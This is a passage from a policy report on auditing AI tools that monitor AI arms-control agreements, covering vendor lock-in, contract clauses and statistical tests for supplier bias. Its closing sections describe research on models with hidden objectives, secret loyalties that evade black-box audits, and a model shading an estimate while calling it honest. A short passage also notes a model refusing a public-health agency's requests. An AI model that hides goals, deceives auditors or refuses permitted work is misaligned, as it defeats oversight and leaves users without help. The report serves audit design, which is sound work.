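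These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a rigged tap when they open it. If they do so only 80% of the time, the chance in the original example drops from 67% to 55%. Advanced chips are particularly difficult to inspect because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image one without destroying it, or how to prove that two are identical. Simpler chips are easier to inspect but slower, so a sensor designed for inspection may have to do less.

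Harack and colleagues also point out that sampling fails if a single altered device can break into a secure system. With one rigged tap among 100, taking 10 apart gives only a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore suits threats that need many rigged devices, such as under-reporting the power use of a whole data centre. Where one device could leak everything, the operator needs other protection, such as cutting outside connections.

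Sampling works for sensors because a rigged one differs physically from a clean one. Ten copies of an AI model contain the same parameters, so if one is biased, all ten are. Examining four copies reveals no more than examining one, and the 67% figure no longer applies. Inspectors also can't open a copy and find the bias the way they might find an extra antenna in a tap.

One advantage of exact copying is that a monitoring body can confirm that the model it runs today is the one it tested last year. It does this by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the model's file that change if any parameter changes. A customer of a hosted model can't make this check because it never has the file, and the maker could give different customers different versions. To look for bias, the body still has to sample the model's answers, since a biased model may go wrong on only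 some companies' cases.

### Neutral institutes and treaty bodies

Past agreements suggest that the first inspectors are unlikely to be neutral. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other directly under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more states, they did so under 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspected under 26% and an existing outside body under 21%.

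Institutions played a larger part in disputes, carrying out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections although they account for only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues think this suggests that an institution's credibility matters when states distrust each other. That is plausible, but 13 cases is a small sample, and agreements with many members may differ from two-party ones in other ways. The study came out of a short research sprint, and it records who carried out the inspections but not who made the equipment.

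If an AI agreement between the United States and China followed the usual pattern, each side would inspect the other with its own tools. Neither would trust the other's model to be neutral. They could still build the sensors together and each run its own model on the same readings, so that any dispute would be over what the readings meant rather than whether they were genuine.

A neutral institute could more realistically build measuring equipment than large models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the organisation behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has developed a network of more than 330 facilities for detecting nuclear explosions. No comparable institute trains frontier AI models. An institute that needed a strong model would probably have to adapt an open-weight model or license a closed one, and would then need to list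 the maker's interests like any other buyer.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a national solution for a future in which the US government runs a single project to build very advanced AI. One of the Energy Department's laboratories would develop verification technology, perhaps with other countries. She recommends separating the people who assess rivals' progress from those who build AI, because the builders could gain from exaggerating that progress. But she also wants Nvidia to get a defence contract to help design controls for AI chips. Nvidia has the expertise, but it also sells the chips that an agreement would restrict. China would have little reason to regard either the laboratory or the company as neutral.

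She also gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which in 1988 jointly tested methods of measuring nuclear explosions to help verify a treaty they had signed in 1974. So rivals can develop monitoring equipment together, at least for a narrow physical measurement.

A treaty body can lose its neutrality through equipment that a member state supplies. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. The commission installed cameras at Iraqi sites, and relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who built and maintained these stations worked for US intelligence. According to the newspaper, they hid antennas in the equipment without the commission's knowledge to intercept Iraqi military communications.

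Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the report supported the accusation. The inspectors had already left the country in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A year later the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Nothing in the report suggested that the antennas had altered the camera pictures or the commission's findings about weapons. The antennas did damage secrecy and trust, which are also at stake in later suspicions about the International Atomic Energy Agency's software.

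The risk for AI monitoring is greatest when a treaty body is short of money and a powerful member offers it a tool, computing capacity or engineers at no charge. If the body accepts, it should at least use its own staff to install and maintain the system, and let other members examine it.

Even a supplier from a neutral country may have a hidden owner. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. Through it, the two agencies sold weakened machines to some governments and read those governments' messages for decades. The Germans left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018.

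Ordinary testing did not protect Crypto AG's customers. According to the reports, the agencies wanted weaknesses that would pass the usual statistical tests and look like human error if anyone found them. The Soviet Union and China avoided the problem by never buying from the company, because they suspected it had links to the West.

A buyer of monitoring tools should therefore trace a company's ownership to whoever ultimately controls it, and ask who pays for its research and who can appoint its managers. Corporate records might not have exposed Crypto AG's owners, who hid their role well. Crypto AG's customers were also at a disadvantage because a weak cipher still delivers every message correctly, so the user sees nothing wrong. A monitoring body is better placed to detect a biased tool, which has to give wrong or slanted answers that the body can compare with another tool's answers to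 the same questions.

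## Contract terms that keep the buyer able to leave

A monitoring body that discovers its supplier has biased a tool still has to be able to replace the tool. The biased tool in the 500-site example catches an average of 8.4 violations a year, while an unbiased one would catch 9. If the body drops the biased tool and needs seven months to get a replacement working, it misses about 4.9 violations that the biased tool would have caught. The replacement catches only 0.6 more a year, so the body needs about eight years to make up the loss. Many officials would keep the biased tool for this reason, and the supplier can predict that.

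If a tested replacement can start in two weeks, the body misses only about 0.3 violations and makes up for that in six or seven months. These figures are rough because some violations would still be under way when the new tool arrived. A body can also keep the old tool running while it prepares the new one. The Pentagon did this when it replaced Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, but for seven months it relied on a supplier it had publicly called a security risk.

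### How lock-in forms

Security certification is often the slowest step. A Pentagon counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). As a result, Claude had little competition. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

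Approval for less sensitive work also takes time. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker describes as months of security testing.

Data formats gradually make it harder for a buyer to leave. Over several years, analysts correct the tool's mistakes, label sites and record which holding company owns which building. If the contract lets the buyer take only the original documents, it loses all of that work when it leaves.

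Workflows and staff habits also make it hard to switch models. A source close to Palantir, whose software gave the military access to Claude, told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple but rebuilding everything around it was slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

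Secret tuning is the hardest form of lock-in to see. A supplier may adapt a model to one customer with extra training, hidden instructions and filters, and treat these as trade secrets. If the monitoring body then tries a second tool that produces fewer alerts, it can't tell whether the new model is worse or lacks an undocumented adjustment. If the tuning used the body's secret cases, a new supplier would need staff with security clearances to repeat the work.

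### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

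Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon said in a statement that the armed forces decide how to use their equipment within the law, and that a company should not insert itself into the chain of command (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

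The dispute also involved an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

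On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new clause. He said that if the company refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

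Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but moving work off Claude took much longer. The Pentagon's order of early March allowed 180 days, until the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

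Estimates of how long it takes to replace Claude range from minutes, for installing another model, to about seven months for the whole job. A treaty body would have fewer systems to change than the Pentagon, but also far less money and no power to give orders to its supplier. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon now uses several models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the change on the unclassified side.

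### What the courts decided

The two designations led to opposite rulings. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one designation unlawful. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a broader law. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

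Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

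The most useful part of the litigation for a monitoring body is the argument over who controls an installed model. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off or change it during an operation. The undisputed evidence before Lin was that the company could not access, alter or stop a model once the Pentagon had it, or see the Pentagon's questions. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter future versions before delivery. Lin was unpersuaded, partly because the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber".

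A monitoring body would have the same problem, because even on its own machines each new version gives the supplier another opportunity for shading.

The Pentagon also had a conflict of interest. Its rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. A monitoring body should have different people assess risks and negotiate contracts. Otherwise, a supplier could claim that the body invented a security concern to get a better deal. The body should also be able to end the contract without giving a reason. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier, and an ordinary exit would have required no proof that Anthropic was dangerous.

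The dispute is good evidence of how hard it is for a buyer to leave. It was about permission to use Claude, and nobody showed that Claude's answers favoured Anthropic.

### Usage limits as restraint and as leverage

A supplier may have good reasons to limit how customers use its model, because it knows where the model fails. If it discloses a limit before the sale, the buyer can go elsewhere. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, did not think the law treated Anthropic's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a security threat. A supplier of monitoring tools might forbid customers to issue findings that no human has reviewed, which an accused company would welcome and a careful monitoring body should too.

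Limits on use give the supplier leverage when it can decide exceptions case by case. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If a treaty body had to ask for an exception before examining a data centre, the supplier would learn about the case and could delay it. That would be a serious problem if the supplier owned shares in the data centre's operator, even if the supplier always answered honestly.

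How a supplier enforces a limit also matters. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract, so Claude did not enforce them. But when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign of bad intent, but an inspector with only two days on site would not have time to wait for a fix.

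A monitoring body should prefer limits on its use of the tools that are written into the contract, apply equally to every company under review and stay fixed while a case is open. The supplier can't see what the body does, so it can fairly ask for some assurance in return. An independent auditor could check the logs and tell the supplier only whether the body has kept to the limits.

Governments can use contracts as leverage too. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a similar designation. A treaty body with an American supplier should record this pressure in its interest register, because China would have reason to ask what else Washington could make the supplier accept.

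### Interruption by the buyer's own government

Anthropic never cut off the Pentagon, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The US government caused the sudden interruptions. On 27 February the federal personnel office blocked Claude with immediate effect, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had lost access to Anthropic's models. Lin blocked the orders on 26 March, after some agencies had gone almost a month without the tool.

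In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most restricted model. The Trump administration, citing national security, had imposed export controls on Anthropic that forced it to pull back its most advanced models. Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The report relies on two anonymous sources, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says the models returned on 1 July.

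The NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. One part of the government was trying to remove the company's products while another was using its newest model, and a third then took that model away. A national monitoring agency can't assume that its government will let it keep its tools, even when both want the same violations found.

A contract gives the agency little protection if a government order stops the supplier from providing the tool. Suppliers usually have no duty to perform when the law forbids it, and compensation would not make up for a missed inspection. The agency can prepare by keeping a working copy of an older version of the tool and asking its government in advance for a written exemption from export rules. It also needs a second tool that the same order would not affect.

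### Interruption by a third state

The greatest danger to a treaty body may come from its supplier's home state, if that state objects to the body's findings. The International Criminal Court (ICC) faced this problem in 2025. The United States is not a member, and in February President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of the United States and Israel. The sanctions named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

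Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the International Criminal Court (ICC) and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The statement does not make clear who switched off the account. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German government-owned company.

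A treaty body that found an American company in violation could face similar pressure. An American supplier would have to obey US sanctions, whatever the contract said, even if it wanted to continue. A Chinese supplier would be in the same position if Beijing objected to a finding. A second supplier from the same country would not solve the problem.

The comparison with the ICC fails in two ways. Email is much easier to replace than a monitoring tool that a body has tested on its own evidence. But the United States never accepted the ICC's authority, while a party to an AI agreement would have accepted the monitoring body's. Negotiators could therefore require every party to promise not to interrupt the body's suppliers or sanction its staff. A state could still break that promise, so the body should also keep a working tool on machines outside the supplier's home country.

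### What US law offers a buyer

US law already contains several useful terms, but the strongest do not cover the agencies most likely to monitor an AI agreement. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-22 on buying AI. It requires federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in through terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. Agencies must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. But the memo exempts AI in national security systems, including those that intelligence agencies use in their work.

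Section 6602 of the defence act for 2026 gives intelligence agencies a weaker substitute, model contract terms that they may use when buying AI. Because the terms are optional, an agency in a hurry can drop them, and a supplier with the best AI system can insist that the agency do so. A monitoring body could make the terms compulsory in its own purchasing rules.

Section 6603 of the same act bars intelligence agencies from directing a supplier to alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint. This would help an agency answer a claim that it had ordered a hostile tool. The section does not stop a supplier from altering a model in its own interest, so the contract has to prohibit that. Congress revisits these rules in its yearly intelligence bill, so a buyer should check the final text of the 2027 bill before copying any of them.

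### Nine clauses and what they cost

If the body runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it gets some of these protections without negotiation, but with a closed model it has to secure them in the contract.

1. Fixed versions. The supplier may not change or withdraw a version while a case that relies on it is open. This lets both sides reproduce an alert. The body pays to keep old software and hardware running, and a fixed model slowly falls behind the companies it monitors.

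2. Notice of changes. The supplier must announce any change to the model, its hidden instructions, its filters or its alert thresholds, perhaps 60 days ahead, so that the body can test it first. The delay also holds up improvements. Urgent security repairs need an exception, with a full explanation within a day or two.

3. Weights held in escrow. A trusted third party keeps a copy of the model's parameters and releases it if the supplier stops the service, goes bankrupt or comes under a state's orders. The copy must include the instructions and the software needed to run the model. Many frontier developers will resist this clause, because a thief could steal their most valuable product from the escrow holder. An export ban could also block the handover, so the holder should be outside the supplier's home country from the start.

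4. Full logs. The body records every question, document, answer, refusal and version number, along with any advice from the supplier's staff. It must hold these records itself. Claude's government version offers a partial precedent, since it records risk scores for users' requests that Anthropic cannot see. The expense is mainly in security, as the logs would tell a spy exactly which sites the body suspects.

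5. Data export. The supplier must hand over the body's data in a format that other tools can read, including labels, corrections and links between companies. A supplier may charge extra or claim that the structure of its database is a trade secret. The body should try an export in the first month, when there is little to lose if it fails.

6. A second certified supplier. Another tool passes the same security checks and stays ready for use. It should come from a firm with different interests and, for a treaty body, a different home country. Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, expected little disruption from losing Claude because it did not depend on one model supplier for any part of its work. The body pays for certification and training twice.

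7. A ban on using monitoring data for products. The supplier may not use the data to train models, plan launches or set prices. This protects the secrets of the supplier's rivals. The body gives up some improvement in the tool, since the supplier can't learn from its cases without permission. Breaches are hard to detect, so the clause needs audit rights and a large penalty.

8. Staff separation. Engineers who see monitoring data may not work on the supplier's competing models or sales during the contract and for a year or two afterwards. This protects secrets but does not cure impaired objectivity. The supplier will charge for setting its engineers aside, and it may not assign its best ones.

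9. A timed replacement drill. Once a year, the body moves real work to the second tool for two weeks and records how long each step takes. It keeps the main tool running in parallel so that no violation goes unseen. Analysts lose time and will make some mistakes with the unfamiliar tool. If the switch takes nine weeks instead of two, a real departure would cost the body about 1.5 missed violations in the earlier example, and a better tool would need nearly two and a half years to make up for them.

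## Testing a tool for shading

A second tool is little use to a monitoring body that doesn't know whether its first one is biased. One alert can't settle that, and a good overall accuracy score can hide the bias, as in the 500-site example. The body has to compare how the tool treats different parties over many cases whose answers it already knows. It can do this in six steps:

1. Write the tests without the supplier.
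2. Build pairs of cases that differ only in the name or nationality of the party.
3. Mix cases with known answers into the tool's real work.
4. Compare detection and false-alarm rates by party.
5. Repeat the tests after every update.
6. Keep the results from the supplier.

### Writing the tests

A supplier knows which cases its tool handles well, and a test built on that knowledge will make the tool look better than it is, even if nobody intends it. Test design can also disadvantage a supplier. In *Value Leakage*, a study of how models' preferences affect their answers, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) developed most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude models first. They warn that this probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors. If a testing body refined its tests on one supplier's tool, that supplier could fairly complain, so the body should choose the cases and set the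 pass mark before it runs any tool.

Testers can choose which names to try from the interest register, which lists who would gain from each finding. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends tests aimed at particular beneficiaries, with matched controls. It also advises governments to obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. The same independence should apply to any AI model that grades the answers.

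### Matched cases

In a matched pair, the tool receives the same chip register, power readings and images twice, once under the supplier's name and once under a rival's. Only the name changes, so a consistent difference in the alerts must come from the name. A single difference is weak evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues used this design for international law in *Poli-Bias* (2026). They built 800 pairs of prompts from 61 accounts of violations such as war crimes, swapping the aggressor and the victim within each pair, and gave them to seven open-weight models. Some pairs named countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. Others served as controls and named countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or invented countries. Rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries also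 changed the answers considerably, so a tester has to measure how much more the answers change when the countries are swapped. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points on a 15-point scale.

Refusals made the scores harder to interpret. In 22% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the stated facts for only one of the two countries. An OpenAI model looked fairly even-handed partly because it often refused to answer about either country. A monitoring body should therefore count refusals separately from alerts.

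Betley and colleagues swapped company names instead. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. In a test closer to monitoring, they had coding agents grade a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

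An analyst can't rely on a tool's own account of its reasoning in place of these comparisons, because the tool may describe a shaded answer as honest. Betley and colleagues also asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the estimate had to be below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its estimate down in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

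Names in a model's instructions can affect its technical work as well as its opinions. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike collected only 250 answers for each of 121 versions of the instructions, and about six versions would differ from the baseline by chance. But mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all raised the rate of serious flaws, which is harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

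### Why removing names may fail

Blacking out names may not remove any bias they cause, because the rest of the evidence often identifies the party. A satellite image may show a building that has appeared in hundreds of news stories. Huawei chips suggest a Chinese operator, and the layout of a log or an engineer's wording can point to a particular company.

A tool's shading may also depend on the language of the evidence. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked small open-weight models from seven developers which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The French model, Mistral, favoured France only when they asked in French. This is one model, and in English it often gave neither of the permitted answers, so the size of the shift is uncertain. *PowerBench* (2026) found that models refused requests at different rates in different languages, but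 the pattern varied by model and the differences largely cancelled out on average. An industry-wide average can therefore hide a language effect in one tool, so the body has to test its own tool in every language its evidence uses.

The body can run each test case under the real name, under another party's name and with no name. If results still differ between parties when names are removed, something else in the files is causing the difference. Testers can then change one clue at a time, for example by putting the same log into both companies' formats. Removing names from everyday work still takes little effort and may help, as long as nobody presents it as proof of fairness.

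### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, mixed in with real work. For compliant cases, the body can use files from sites that inspectors have examined and cleared. For violations, it can take the records of a large permitted training run and remove the run from the site's declaration, so that the power readings no longer match what the operator declared.

A small unit outside the analysis team should keep the list of seeded cases. The unit must withdraw each case before it reaches anyone who could act on it, or a simulated violation could become a real accusation. Some seeded alerts should reach the analysts, because analysts can also miss a violation by dismissing a correct alert. If the supplier hosts the tool, the supplier receives the seeded files too, which is another reason to run the tool on the body's own machines.

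### How many cases a test needs

Testers first choose how often they are willing to be wrong. At 5% significance, an unbiased tool has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck. At 80% power, the test catches a tool with the suspected bias four times out of five. If *a* and *b* are the two rates to tell apart and *m* is their average, the number of cases for each group is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

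The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. For false-alarm rates of 2% and 5%, *m* is 0.035 and the expression in square brackets equals 0.727. Squaring that and dividing by 0.03² gives about 590 compliant cases per group. For detection rates of 90% and 60%, the bracketed expression equals 1.68 and the formula gives 32 violations per group.

| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
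|---|---|
| False alarms: 2% and 5% | About 590 compliant cases |
| False alarms: 2% and 3% | About 3,800 compliant cases |
| Detection: 90% and 60% | 32 violations |
| Detection: 90% and 80% | About 200 violations |
| Detection: 90% and 85% | About 690 violations |

Testing a tool's false alarm rate takes more cases because false alarms are rare. Among 590 compliant files, a 2% rate would produce about 12 false alarms and a 5% rate about 30.

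Testing matched pairs, with each file submitted under both names, can reduce these numbers. If the tool raises the same false alerts under both names, plus some extra ones under the rival's, only the extra ones matter. Six of them, with none in the other direction, would be enough to suggest shading, because a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row only about 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of seeing six, the body needs about 260 compliant files. To test for the gap in detection rates, it needs about 25 simulated violations. If the alerts under the two names overlap less, the numbers rise towards those in the table.

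Ten versions of one file do not count as ten cases, because the tool will tend to make the same mistake on all of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asks most of its questions in six wordings but treats the six as a single unit in the statistics.

Running the tests is affordable. Two groups, each with 590 compliant cases and 32 violations, make 1,244 files. At the model prices of $50 or $100 a site from the earlier comparison of Kimi and Opus, one full round would cost about $62,000 to $124,000. Preparing realistic files will probably cost more than running them.

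### When real violations are rare

A body that relied on real cases would need years to test a tool for shading. In the earlier example, the supplier's side has 100 sites and its rivals have 400. Because the rival group is larger, the body needs only about 400 compliant reviews on the supplier's side to tell a 2% false-alarm rate from a 5% one, but collecting them still takes four years. Telling 90% detection from 60% takes about 17 violations on the supplier's side, which has two a year, so the body would wait more than eight years. It would also have to learn about every violation the tool missed. These figures understate the wait, because the same sites are reviewed each year and are not really new cases.

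Slight shading against rivals could go undetected for much longer. If the tool's false-alarm rate were 3% for rivals and 2% for the supplier's side, detecting the gap with the same confidence would take about 25 years of real reviews, and rivals would face about four extra false alerts in each of those years.

The body therefore has to simulate violations if it wants to measure detection before a contract ends. Testers can simulate only the violations they think of, though, and a state may hide a training run in some other way. A tool that catches 90% of simulated violations for every party has treated the parties alike in the test, but it may catch far fewer real violations.

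### Unequal results without shading

A gap in error rates between parties is a reason to investigate, but it can have an innocent cause. Suppose a tool has a 2% false-alarm rate on complete records and a 6% rate on patchy ones, whoever owns the site. If 10% of the supplier's sites and 75% of its rivals' sites keep patchy records, the overall rates are 2.4% and 5%. These rates look much like the biased tool's, but this tool treats records of the same quality the same way. Testers can check for this by comparing the parties' rates separately for complete and patchy records.

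Countries may also differ in ways that ought to affect a judgment. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) defines bias as the distance between a country's actual characteristics and a model's representation of them, so treating every country identically could be a bias. This definition is reasonable for a model that forecasts foreign policy but risky for compliance work, where a state with a poor record would attract more alerts on the same evidence. The body can consider a party's history when it decides which sites to inspect, but the tool's reading of a power log should not depend on that history.

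Even a gap in matched pairs may be unrelated to the supplier's interest. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts. Agreement fell for all four when the text was attributed to "a person from China". The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the largest drop, about six percentage points. In one case it rejected a text supporting Taiwan's independence because it expected a Chinese author to hold the official view.

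So a matched test can show that a name changes the result, but not why. Whatever the reason, the body should stop relying on the affected alerts until someone has corrected the tool. Accusing the supplier of bad faith requires knowing the reason, which takes evidence from outside the test.

### Retesting after every update

Kaplan cites a study that queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested.

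Kaplan's method first compares two samples from the same unchanged model. They should differ only by chance, and the spread between them indicates how much noise to expect. He then trains copies of the model on known amounts of harmful medical advice to check that the method detects the change. A monitoring body could similarly instruct a copy of its tool to be lenient toward one company and check that its tests detect the leniency. If they don't, a clean result for the real tool is little evidence that it treats companies equally.

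A tool's settings can also affect what a test finds. One of the two small models Kaplan tested can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the body should test its tool in every setting it uses for real work.

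Anyone reporting "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed. If a new version gives the same result as the old one on all 100 test files, it could still differ on up to 3% of cases, since a test of 100 files would miss a difference that common about 5% of the time.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. An unbiased tool that faces 12 tests a year at 5% significance has a 46% chance of failing at least one. The body can repeat a failed test on fresh cases before it acts. An unbiased tool has a 1 in 400 chance of failing both tests, but requiring two failures also lowers the chance of catching a biased tool from 80% to 64%. Comparing many parties at once also raises the risk of false alarms, so Finke and Casper, who tested seven companies' models, set a stricter standard for each result.

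### Keeping the results from the supplier

A supplier that sees the test files can improve its tool's performance on those files without improving it elsewhere. This doesn't require cheating, because engineers naturally work on the failures they see. The results are also sensitive, because a table of detection rates by type of site would show a monitored party, which may be the supplier itself, where the tool is weakest.

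However, complete secrecy would leave faults uncorrected. The body can describe a fault in general terms, such as too many false alerts at sites with incomplete power records, without sharing the files. If the body intends to end a contract over the results, the supplier deserves a chance to challenge them. The supplier could then see a sample of the cases, which the body would never use again. In a treaty body, the parties could receive the overall rates for each party without the underlying cases.

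### What access a tester needs

Comparing answers works best for shading that affects many cases. It may miss a model that favours someone only in rare circumstances, and testers may then need to examine more than the answers. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training. Four teams then tried to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. Those three could study the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only put questions to the model.

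Later work suggests that access to the parameters matters less than this result implies. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, including some with a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. With software that generated and tried many prompts, it reached 58%. It did worse with tools that read a model's internal activity, and on the models trained most strongly against confessing, these tools slightly reduced its success. The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, so skilled people might make better use of such tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that they helped to uncover a racial bias, but that one of them made an age bias harder to find.

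Checking the training data looks more useful. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician. They found that questioning the models rarely exposed this, even when testers knew whom to suspect, while a check of the training data did pick out suspicious examples. Knowing whom to suspect still improved the odds of detection, which is a further use for the interest register.

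A buyer should therefore ask first for the tool's hidden instructions and the records of any training the supplier did for the monitoring job. This is a smaller request than asking for all of a frontier model's training data, which few developers would hand over. The parameters are also useful, if only because they let testers ask unlimited questions without the supplier watching. Developers of open-weight models release the parameters but usually not the training data. If the model is closed and runs on its maker's computers, testers may see only its answers, which can let them rule out broad shading but not a narrow, deliberate bias.

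### Models that recognise tests
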